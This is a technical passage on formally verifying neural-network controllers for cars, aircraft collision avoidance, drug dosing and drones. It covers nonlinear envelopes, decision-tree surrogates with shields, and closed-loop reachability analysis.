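The cruise-control query contains v² and products of variables, but standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. They also require one region of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs, while a monitor can nest "and" and "or" freely and mix conditions on inputs with conditions on outputs. Expanding the nested conditions into separate cases is infeasible for larger problems, because the queries for aircraft collision avoidance contain up to 112 distinct conditions, which can combine in as many as 39 trillion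 ways.

General SMT solvers accept such a query without changes, but the network makes it too hard for them to solve. Teuber and colleagues tried six tools on a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 neurons. Three hit a 12-hour limit, one ran out of memory, and two returned "unknown". Their own algorithm, Mosaic, took 87 seconds.

Mosaic first encloses each nonlinear term between straight lines. Suppose the closing speed s ranges from 0 to 10 m/s and the condition is p > s²/10. Over this range, the curve s²/10 lies between the lines s − 2.5 and s. Every state that satisfies the true condition therefore satisfies p > s − 2.5, so the verifier can safely use this linear condition instead. The linear condition also admits some states that fail the true one, such as s = 10 and p = 8. Mosaic keeps the original condition alongside the linear ones for later use.

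It then cuts the input space into tiles. Within a tile, every linear condition on the inputs is either true throughout or false throughout. Mosaic combines all the forbidden outputs for a tile into one query, so the verifier analyses each part of the input space only once. This left about 19,000 queries in the case with 39 trillion combinations, and 20 for cruise control.

An existing verifier, nnenum, answers these queries. Each counterexample lies in a region where the same ReLUs are on and the network is a single linear formula. An SMT solver checks whether any point in that region violates the original, nonlinear conditions. If none does, Mosaic discards the region as a false alarm. This check is feasible because the solver needs only one variable per network input (two for cruise control), however many neurons there are. For the four-layer network, the check removed 1,889 false regions.

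More line segments give a tighter enclosure but require more queries, and the best balance is hard to predict. On the same network, verification took 87, 300 and 139 seconds with successively finer enclosures. Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions whatever the enclosure, but its worst-case run time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Results for cars and aircraft

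The four-layer cruise-control network was unsafe. On about 3% of its inputs, it chose an action outside the envelope, and simulations from those regions ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions that the verifier had found. The new network was provably safe except at gaps below 0.08 with the relative speed between −2 and 0.1, where an emergency brake could take over. For comparison, they ran four tools that follow the controller and plant together over time. One proved safety for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states, and the other three proved nothing.

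These networks were used to test the method and were not realistic car controllers. The experiments set both A and B to 100, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

The collision-avoidance test was closer to practice. It used networks for VCAS, the simplified vertical system mentioned earlier, which advise a pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. These networks, with six layers of 45 neurons (270 ReLUs), were the largest that Teuber and colleagues verified. The envelope came from an earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues. An advisory is unsafe if it can lead to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The check covered intruders in level flight, relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft would meet.

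| Previous advisory | Result | Run time | Counterexample regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
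| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the network's advice when the advice changes to a descent. An avoidable near collision follows six seconds later. For "do not climb", the straight-line enclosures alone produced false counterexamples, so the proof succeeded only with the final SMT check.

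The two "safe" results hold only when the intruder is flying level. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples in both cases when the intruder was climbing or descending. They also followed earlier work in leaving out the advisory "clear of conflict", so the proofs cover only the other advisories, and a network that always reported "clear of conflict" would technically pass. Each region counted in the table is one linear piece of the network, so the counts don't measure how much of the state space is unsafe or how often an aircraft would enter the unsafe part.

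Another experiment compared verification with testing. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. The verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, although the researchers had expected the network to be safe or almost safe. It confirmed 72 unsafe regions with concrete counterexamples. The analysis took 4.1 hours, with each SMT check limited to four seconds.

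The test flights had missed the problem because their wind was drawn uniformly at random. The airship fails only under particular sequences of gusts, which random draws almost never produce. The proof of the envelope had to cover every sequence of gusts within the limits, so the verifier had to check the rare ones too.

### If the plant model is wrong

The cruise-control proof is correct, but it assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. Suppose the front car is driving at 20 m/s, the car behind at 30 m/s, and the gap is 12 m. The envelope lets the car behind hold its speed, because the gap exceeds 11 m. If the front car then brakes at 5 m/s², the gap keeps closing at 10 m/s even if the car behind immediately brakes equally hard, and the cars collide after 1.2 seconds. The front car needs 40 m to stop and the car behind needs 90 m, so the gap would have to exceed 50 m to avoid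 a collision.

Prebet and colleagues proved a stronger envelope for highway driving, in which the other car may brake or accelerate at any time within known limits. The car controlled by the network may also react late or brake less than fully, within limits. They then tried to verify networks trained in a public driving simulator and found that the simulator did not match its written specification. "Brake" always slows the car in the specification, but in the simulator's default configuration it only lowered a target speed, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up.

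They changed that setting and trained a new network. The verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so training had hardly ever penalized the network for following too closely. Behind a car that did brake hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Using the same monitor formula to override its unsafe actions during the drive prevented all of these crashes.

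Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and added frequent emergency braking to its training. It completed 1,000 runs behind a braking car without a crash, which by the earlier formula supports a failure rate of at most about 0.3% under those test conditions. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car.

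In a few dozen of these simulations, the car crashed even though it braked fully from a state where the proof guarantees that braking prevents a crash. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in coarse time steps. With finer steps, the crash disappeared. Prebet and colleagues trust their model over the simulator throughout, but concede that a model is not always right when the two disagree. Establishing how real cars behave requires measurements on the road.

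### Where envelopes come from, and which good actions they reject

The VCAS and airship envelopes came from earlier published proofs. For a new plant, engineers have to find an invariant, which is usually the difficult step. Control theory has long studied one suitable kind, the robust control invariant set. In every state of such a set, the controller has a permitted action that keeps the plant inside the set despite any disturbance within given limits. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) formally derives that an envelope built on such a set satisfies the dL safety formula, so engineers can compute the set numerically and still obtain a proof.

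The whole track is such a set for the cart. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 is added to each step, the envelope permits any push u for which 1.2x + u lies between −0.9 and 0.9. At x = 1, this is any u from −2.1 to −0.3.

This envelope is much wider than the earlier hand-written one, which permits only pushes between 0.5|x| and |x| towards the centre. The hand-written envelope rejects u = −1.1x only because the push exceeds the chosen limit of |x|. That rule leaves the cart 0.1|x| from the centre, closer than the reference does. The wider envelope accepts the rule, but it also accepts a controller that parks the cart near the end of the track, so unlike the hand-written one, it doesn't guarantee that the cart settles.

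A counterexample therefore proves only that the network left the envelope, not that the car will crash. The first highway network had 14,917 counterexample regions, and simulations started from them ended in 538 crashes under normal traffic and 3,593 behind a braking car. Some of the remaining regions may contain reasonable driving. A team that gets a counterexample should simulate it before deciding whether to retrain the network or widen the envelope.

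Guarding against errors in the plant model makes this worse. In the two-car example, allowing for a front car that brakes hard raises the required gap from 10 m to 50 m. A network that follows at 40 m now fails, even though front cars rarely brake that hard. Whoever builds the model has to decide which behaviour of other drivers is rare enough to leave out, and cannot settle that by proof.

### Choosing an invariant that keeps the query linear

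Mosaic is needed because the cruise-control monitor is nonlinear. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a different application, a network that sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit, because too high a concentration can damage the kidneys.

In their model, the concentration after a dose D rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body removes it:

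C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

Here k_a and k_e are the rates of absorption and removal, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. The formula is nonlinear in time but linear in the dose D, so the height of the peak is proportional to D and its timing doesn't depend on D. With k_a = 1 and k_e = 0.1 per hour, for example, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours and equals 0.77·D/V.

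The network is therefore safe if, at every decision, the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 mg per litre, the current concentration is 12 mg per litre and V is 50 litres. The new dose may add at most 8 mg per litre at its peak, which allows a dose of about 517 mg. Sirman and colleagues proved in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant, that this condition protects the patient through any number of doses. The proof requires each dose to peak before the next is given, so the contributions of earlier doses can only fall. Marabou, an ordinary verifier, can check the linear condition on the network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

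The Rocq proof covers all patients in the model, but the network has to be checked separately for each patient's constants. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result. Finally, the total in the formal statement includes only the doses the controller has given. It omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug influences the first dose.

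Sirman and colleagues use a simplified model that treats the body as one well-mixed volume. They did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a controller that gave almost no antibiotic would still satisfy the safety condition. They also note that not every system has a linear condition that is strong enough. In cruise control, for example, braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a linear condition must require a longer gap than necessary at some speeds.

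## Extracting a readable substitute and deciding what its proof is worth

A team that has neither an older controller nor an envelope can train a surrogate to imitate the network and use the surrogate as the reference. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether x is less than 0, until it reaches a leaf that specifies an action. The tests and leaves are the tree's nodes.

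For the cart, a decision tree with one split might command −0.45 on the right half of the track and 0.5 on the left, which are the network's average actions on the two halves. On the right, the next state is 1.2x − 0.45, which lies between −0.45 and 0.75. On the left, it is 1.2x + 0.5, which lies between −0.7 and 0.5. These two short calculations prove that the tree keeps the cart on the track forever. But the cart never settles, because the tree pushes with a force of 0.45 even at the centre, where the network applies no force.

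### Imitation with data aggregation

The simplest way to train a tree is to run the network, record its action in every state it visits, and fit the tree to these pairs. But a good controller rarely visits the states in which a bad one ends up. From x = 1, the network moves the cart to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027, and the cart never crosses to the left. The tree above moves it from 1 to 0.75, 0.45, 0.09 and then −0.342. Data collected only from runs that started on the right would not include that last state, so the tree's action there would be a guess and could lead to further errors.

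Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the DAgger ("dataset aggregation") algorithm in 2011 to deal with this. It first trains a tree on the network's runs. Then it runs the tree, computes the network's action in each state the tree visited, adds those states and actions to the data and trains a new tree. At −0.342, for example, the network would output 0.342. After a number of rounds, the data cover the states that the trees themselves reach.

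### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a wrong action

DAgger normally treats all wrong actions as equally bad, so the tree spends many of its nodes on states where the choice hardly matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), changed this in an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the network's Q-function: Q(s, a) is the total reward still to come if the controller takes action a in state s and follows the network afterwards. With V(s) for the total when the network also chooses the first action, the weight of a state is

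w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst action there. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is flying away from the paddle, but just before the ball arrives it can lose the point. If the worst move costs 0.01 points in one state and 1 point in another, VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often when it samples the training data. A standard tree-learning program then fits the tree, and VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

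When a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as Q. A state where two actions have probabilities of 99% and 1% gets a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, while an even split gets zero. These weights measure how uneven the probabilities are, which may differ from how much harm a mistake would do.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a task where counting mistakes can be a misleading way to judge a policy. One policy makes only a few mistakes per run, however long the run, and earns nothing, while another makes mistakes at a fixed fraction of steps and earns almost the full reward. They prove that a policy trained with the weighted loss gives up little reward if its weighted error is small, but the proof needs a convex loss function. Decision trees don't have one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER.

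On Pong, VIPER produced much smaller decision trees than DAgger did for the same score. The original network read the screen, while the trees received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459.

### What solvers proved about the trees

Each leaf of a tree covers a box of states in which the action is constant or follows one simple formula. *VESPA* (2026), a method for verifying tree policies, cuts a box of possible states along the tree's questions so that each piece has a single action, then moves each piece forward through the plant's equations and repeats the process for the next step. The pieces are also boxes, so the cut adds no error. But a tree with L leaves can cut each box into as many as L pieces at every step, so the number of boxes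 can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Bastani and colleagues used other solvers and proved a different kind of property on each task.

| Task | Tree | What they proved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | At five sampled states, the action stays the same if every input changes by less than a computed amount (0.5 to 2.8) | Covers single decisions, not whole games |
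| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 nodes | The repaired tree never misses the ball | The ball has a minimum vertical speed |
| Balancing a pole while the cart moves right | 3 nodes are enough for a perfect score | The pole stays up for ten steps | Linear approximation of the plant |
| Bringing a pole to rest upright | 3 nodes, with linear formulas at the leaves | The pole settles if every state variable starts within 0.03 of the target | Polynomial approximation of the plant |

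The Atari check took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a neural-network verifier from 2017, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex was checking a different network that had the same seven inputs, so the comparison shows only roughly how much easier trees are to verify.

For simplified Pong, the proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the player can never lose. The tree had played perfectly in simulation, but the solver found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Either adding a question to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and each proof then took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and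 colleagues could not tell whether it failed on others.

The pole-balancing results are weaker. The proof covers only ten steps, while the test runs lasted 200. When the goal was to bring the pole to rest, neither the network nor its tree was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a new tree to imitate a classical controller, so the stability proof is for a tree that was not extracted from a neural network.

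### Synthesising a program together with its invariant

VIPER extracts a tree first and leaves the proof for later. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a program and its safety proof together. An engineer supplies a template with unknown coefficients. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the template is

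action = θ₁η + θ₂ω.

The search starts with both coefficients at zero. It makes small random changes to them, runs the resulting programs, and shifts the coefficients towards values that imitate the network more closely. Unsafe states carry a large penalty, so the search favours safety over imitation. In one example, the search produced −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back harder the further it leans and the faster it falls.

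A second solver then looks for a polynomial E(s) that meets three conditions:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

A run that starts with E ≤ 0 then never reaches an unsafe state, so "E ≤ 0" is an inductive invariant. In the cart example, the program is u = −0.95x and E(x) = x² − 1, which is positive exactly when the cart is off the track. The next state is 0.25x, so E changes by 0.0625x² − x², which is never positive, and the program therefore keeps the cart on the track.

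If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method picks one starting state and halves the region around it until a proof succeeds. It then picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and synthesises another program for it. The result is a list of the form "if the state satisfies invariant 1, use program 1; otherwise, if it satisfies invariant 2, use program 2". The process may never finish, but it produced one to four programs for each of 15 simulated systems, and the slowest case took just over 20 minutes.

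Zhu and colleagues also tried to train such a program directly, without a network to imitate. For a pendulum with a weak motor, neither of two training methods found a safe linear program, but a search guided by the network found one quickly. So the network can help find a safe program even if only the program is deployed.

### Three ways to use the proof

All these proofs concern the surrogate. The network may act differently in some state that was in neither the training data nor the tests, and one such action can cause a crash. Zhu and colleagues say that a safety proof for their program does not carry over to the network. A team can still use the proof by deploying the surrogate, letting the surrogate supervise the network, or proving a bound on how far the two disagree.

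**Deploying the surrogate** is the simplest option, because the proof then covers the controller that runs. However, the surrogate usually performs worse than the network it replaces. On all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' systems, the program alone took longer to reach a steady state than the network did with the program supervising it.

A tree with constant actions can also wear out hardware. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, extracted a tree of depth 7 from a network that balances a pole by applying a continuous force. A tree normally tests one variable at a time, so they added an input that combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity. The tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. But the network held the pole almost still, while the tree rocked it between two positions and rapidly reversed the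 force, as the one-question tree does with the cart. On a real machine, this chattering could cause severe wear. Al-Tamari and Kadour call the bounded rocking a mathematical proof of stability, but their evidence comes from simulation. They also report a swing of about ±0.5 radians, which is inconsistent with their failure limit of ±0.209.

A formula that performs well on average can still fail at its task. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard studied short formulas that swing a pendulum upright. One published formula had an average penalty of 150 per run, against 149 for a deep network. When they changed only the numerical method that the simulator uses to advance the equations, the formula's average penalty rose to 703 and the network's fell to 138. They proved that under the new method, the formula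 can trap the pendulum in a cycle in which it never settles upright. Another formula, which they had extracted themselves, had such a cycle even in the simulator used for training.

Cyranka and colleagues found no stable cycle of this kind for the deep network on the pendulum, although some of its runs had unusually high penalties. On a second task, they proved that the deep network also had cycles, but much milder ones. Simplifying a controller can therefore introduce failures the original didn't have, so a team that deploys a surrogate has to test and verify it as a new controller.

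**Letting the surrogate program override the network only when necessary** keeps most of the network's performance. At each step, Zhu and colleagues' system predicts the state that would follow from the network's action. If that state satisfies the invariant, the system takes the network's action. Otherwise it takes the program's action, which is proven to keep the plant within the invariant. This arrangement is called a shield. The guarantee holds however poorly the program imitates the network, although a poor imitation may cause more interruptions.

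In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps per system, the unshielded networks failed on eight of the 15 systems, and the shield prevented all of these failures. The table lists five of those eight systems.

| System | Failed runs, network alone | Interventions by the shield | Steps to a steady state: shielded network | Steps to a steady state: program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
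| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with 18 variables | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

Even on the oscillator, the shield intervened in only about 2% of the 5 million decisions, and 74% of those interventions stopped an unsafe action. The shield added less than 10% to computing time on every system except the oscillator, where it added 21%. The guarantee depends on the plant's equations because both the proof and the prediction at each step use them.

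**Proving a bound on the disagreement** between the tree and the network lets the network run without supervision. The cart's one-question tree is too crude for this. It differs from the network by up to 0.5, and the next state under the tree can be as high as 0.75, so the bound on the next state under the network is 1.25, which is off the track. Adding questions at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 gives a tree with four leaves. If each leaf again commands the network's average action, the largest difference is 0.25, and the next state under the tree lies between −0.45 and 0.525. The next state under the network therefore lies between −0.7 and 0.775, so the network also keeps the cart on the track.

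A neural-network verifier can establish such a bound with one ε-equivalence query per leaf, much as it does for an existing controller. If the actions come from a list, some queries will almost certainly fail, because the straight edges of the boxes rarely follow the boundaries where the network switches actions. The team then needs another argument for the boxes whose queries fail.

### Why measured fidelity is not a bound

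Papers on extraction usually report fidelity, the share of sampled states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. Even when fidelity is high, the two can be likely to disagree at some point in a long run. If each step independently has a 99% chance of agreement, they agree throughout a 200-step run with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To raise this to 95%, they would have to agree on about 99.97% of steps.

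Errors tend to cluster in difficult states, which makes average fidelity even less informative. Suppose a car needs to brake hard in 1% of the sampled states. A tree that never brakes hard but copies the network everywhere else will crash, even though its fidelity is 99%.

The difference between the network's and the tree's chances of failure can be bounded without assuming independence. If both start from the same state and face the same random events, they pass through the same states until they first disagree. Their chances of failure therefore differ by at most the chance that they disagree at some point in the run. If the average rate of disagreement per step is ε, that chance is at most Hε for a run of H steps. With ε = 1% and H = 200, the bound is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a difference of at most half a percentage point over 200 steps, the two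 may disagree on at most one decision in 40,000.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) encountered this problem in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They trained teams of simulated drones to find three targets on a 20-by-20 grid while exchanging short messages. For a team of five, they extracted a decision tree for each drone from 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes (questions) at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. At depth 15, fidelity was 78.2% when the trees received only the drones' raw observations and 97.9% when they also received hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target.

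Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in random systems. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. Its calculated chance of a collision was 0.3% per run, below the limit of 1%. But with ε = 2.1% and 200 steps, the bound on the network's collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is vacuous, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

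They therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. The three safety results they compared differed between the networks and the tree by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the chance of finding all three targets differed by 4.4 points. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was close enough to risk a collision, which may explain why the safety results were so similar. This is reasonable evidence about the networks, but it comes from testing and would support the same collision rate if nobody had extracted a tree.

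Even the figure of 0.3% is an estimate, because the PRISM model bases the other drones' behaviour on 1,000 recorded runs. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that it is a proven upper bound. For seven drones, they add up the possible calibration error over all 21 pairs and get 1.68 percentage points. This error alone exceeds the 1% limit, so they are wrong to conclude that the total stays well below it.

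### Whether a tree with thousands of nodes is readable

At 40 questions per page, a tree with 1,800 questions fills 45 pages, and each drone has its own tree. A person can trace any single decision in at most 15 questions, but can hardly tell from the whole tree what the drone will do in general. Zhu and colleagues' programs are much shorter but can also be hard to understand. Their pendulum program has three branches, each with a simple linear formula, but the condition for entering the first is a polynomial with thirteen terms.

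Smaller trees are easier to read but imitate the network less well. In the drone experiment, reducing the depth from 15 to 10 lowered fidelity from 97.9% to 91.2%. On Pong, gaining the last point of the score required six times as many nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes an extracted tree step by step and records the performance after each cut, so a team can choose how much reward to give up for a shorter tree.

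Farooq and Iqbal instead treat the full tree as something for a program to verify, and suggest that human auditors read only small parts of it, of 8 to 15 nodes, along the paths that lead to likely collisions. On this view, the full tree only has to be easy for a solver to check. That is a good reason to extract a tree with thousands of nodes, since a solver can often check it faster than the network.

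Whether people can read the surrogate tree affects what it can replace in the chip flow. Engineers read a register-transfer description partly to catch wrong behaviour that no written rule forbids. A solver checks only the properties it is given. If nobody can read the tree, people have to find such mistakes by reviewing the list of properties and watching simulated runs, as they would when verifying the network directly.

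## Checking the controller together with the system it steers

With an envelope, checking single decisions is enough to give a guarantee about whole runs, but only because someone has already proved a theorem about the plant. Without such a theorem, a verifier has to examine the network and the plant together, because a controller can satisfy many input-output properties and still crash the machine it steers.

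### How correct decisions add up to a crash

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls open-loop checks step-wise and closed-loop checks multi-step. The step-wise tools are more mature, but they don't account for how small errors can compound over a long run, or for how each action helps determine which states the controller encounters next.

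Suppose the cart's controller is u = −0.19x, so each step moves the cart from x to x′ = 1.01x. The controller always pushes towards the centre. Moving the cart by 0.1 changes the push by only 0.019, and the cart never drifts outwards by more than 0.01 in one step. A verifier could prove all three properties over the whole track, yet a cart that starts at 0.5 leaves the track after 70 steps.

The ACAS Xu networks have a similar gap. One of their best-known test properties requires the network to command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this by commanding a left turn whenever the intruder is slightly left of the nose and a right turn whenever it is slightly right. The network would command a turn every second, but the aircraft would fly straight at the intruder.

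Some one-step checks cover whole runs because they prove an invariant, a property that remains true after every step if it was true before it. "The cart is on the track" is an invariant under the original network, but not under u = −0.19x, which moves the cart from 1 to 1.01, off the track. For most plants, "has not crashed yet" is not an invariant, because a system can be in a state where a crash is unavoidable, such as a car heading for a wall one metre away at 30 m/s.

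### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tested whether the 45 networks, which imitate a large table of advisories, prevent collisions. They counted a state as a collision if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Each run had to start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the networks' range.

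The assumptions made the networks' task much easier than it would be in a real system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. Earlier simulations with noisy sensors and imperfect control had estimated the chance of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but they could not show whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions. Under the ideal assumptions, any collision would be caused by the networks.

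Bak and Tran first changed the system slightly so that it rounds the state to a grid before each decision, for example with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5° in heading. The network then gives the same advisory everywhere in a grid cell, so they can run it once per cell instead of reasoning about its neurons. This works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few inputs.

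The search starts from the collisions. By symmetry, the program can place the intruder at the origin, flying east. It then divides all possible collision states into boxes. The grid above has 4 boxes for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the aircraft are flying level or closing vertically, which multiply to 1,267,200 cases.

For each case, the program works back one second at a time. Suppose the last advisory was "strong left". The turn rate is constant during that second, so the program can run the equations of motion backwards exactly and find every state from which a strong left turn leads into the box. It then runs the network on each grid cell that overlaps this set and keeps only the cells where the network commands "strong left". It does this for all five networks that could have been active, since the choice of network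 depends on the advisory before "strong left".

If no states remain, no state leads to that collision. If some remaining states lie beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system can reach the collision from a permitted start. The program then runs the original networks, without rounding, from one of those starts. If the original system avoids the collision, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

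The first attempt covered all permitted speeds. It usually found a collision within a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one, the aircraft the network was steering was slow and could not get out of the way in time, even though the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably require retraining, or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

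In another, more worrying case, an intruder was approaching from behind and the own aircraft was already moving clear of its path. The networks commanded a turn that brought the own aircraft back into the intruder's way. Designers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure even if it causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

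A third collision came at the end of a 159-second run. A few seconds earlier, the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed through the point directly behind the aircraft, where its value jumps from −π to π. The physical situation had hardly changed, but one of the network's inputs had moved from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

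They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. The program proved the rounded system safe with a finer grid and the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, roughly the speed of sound. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 950 to 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and further refinement found a collision in the original system with the own aircraft flying at 964.1 ft/s.

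The proof covers only the rounded system, so it applies in flight only if the aircraft's software also rounds the state before each decision. Rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each at 1,000 ft/s, cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass too close between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

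They also compared their search with random simulation under the same ideal assumptions, with starting points spread evenly over the operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each kind of encounter.

| | Level flight | Vertical separation closing |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
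| Fastest own aircraft in a collision from the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

The collisions in the second column are harder to find by simulation because they also require the right starting value for the time until vertical separation is lost. At 0.07 collisions per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none. A team that ran one such batch could correctly claim a failure rate below 2 in a million, even though collisions can still occur. All the simulated collisions in level flight also involved an intruder flying at 927.6 ft/s or more, while the backward search found one with an intruder at 390.1 ft/s.

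An earlier analysis of HCAS, the simplified horizontal system, worked forwards and took 227 processor hours with both speeds fixed. At the same speeds, the backward method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds, which is at most about two processor hours on a machine of this size. However, the forward analysis didn't rely on rounding and could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

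Other tools work backwards through the network alone to find all inputs that lead to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds for a VCAS network, while an approximate one, PREMAP, found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. A team can use the results to decide where to collect more training data. But the results cover only single decisions, so they don't establish whether the aircraft would ever enter the unsafe region.

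### Following every state forwards

The more common approach computes the reachable set, which is all the states the closed loop can enter from the permitted starting states. Computing this set exactly is usually too hard, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe over the steps covered.

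Suppose the cart starts between 0.5 and 1. A simple tool bounds the plant and the network separately, so 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and the network's action lies between −0.9 and −0.45. Adding the lower ends and then the upper ends gives a next state between −0.3 and 0.75. The true range is much smaller, because the next state is 0.3x, which lies between 0.15 and 0.3. As in the earlier interval arithmetic, the lower bound of −0.3 combines values from two different positions, adding 1.2x at x = 0.5 to the network's action at x = 1.

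Each further step starts from the range computed before it, so the excess grows:

| Step | True range | Plant and network bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.045 to 0.09 | −1.035 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.0135 to 0.027 | −2.322 to 2.475 |

By the second step, the computed range extends past both ends of the track, even though the real cart is almost at the centre. The tool can therefore no longer prove that the cart stays on the track.

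A tool can avoid this by describing the set with a formula instead of two end points. The start becomes x = 0.75 + 0.25z, where z can be any number from −1 to 1. The plant contributes 1.2x = 0.9 + 0.3z, and the network's action on this range is −0.9x = −0.675 − 0.225z. The sum is 0.225 + 0.075z, which lies between 0.15 and 0.3. Most of the uncertainty cancels because both terms depend on the same unknown start.

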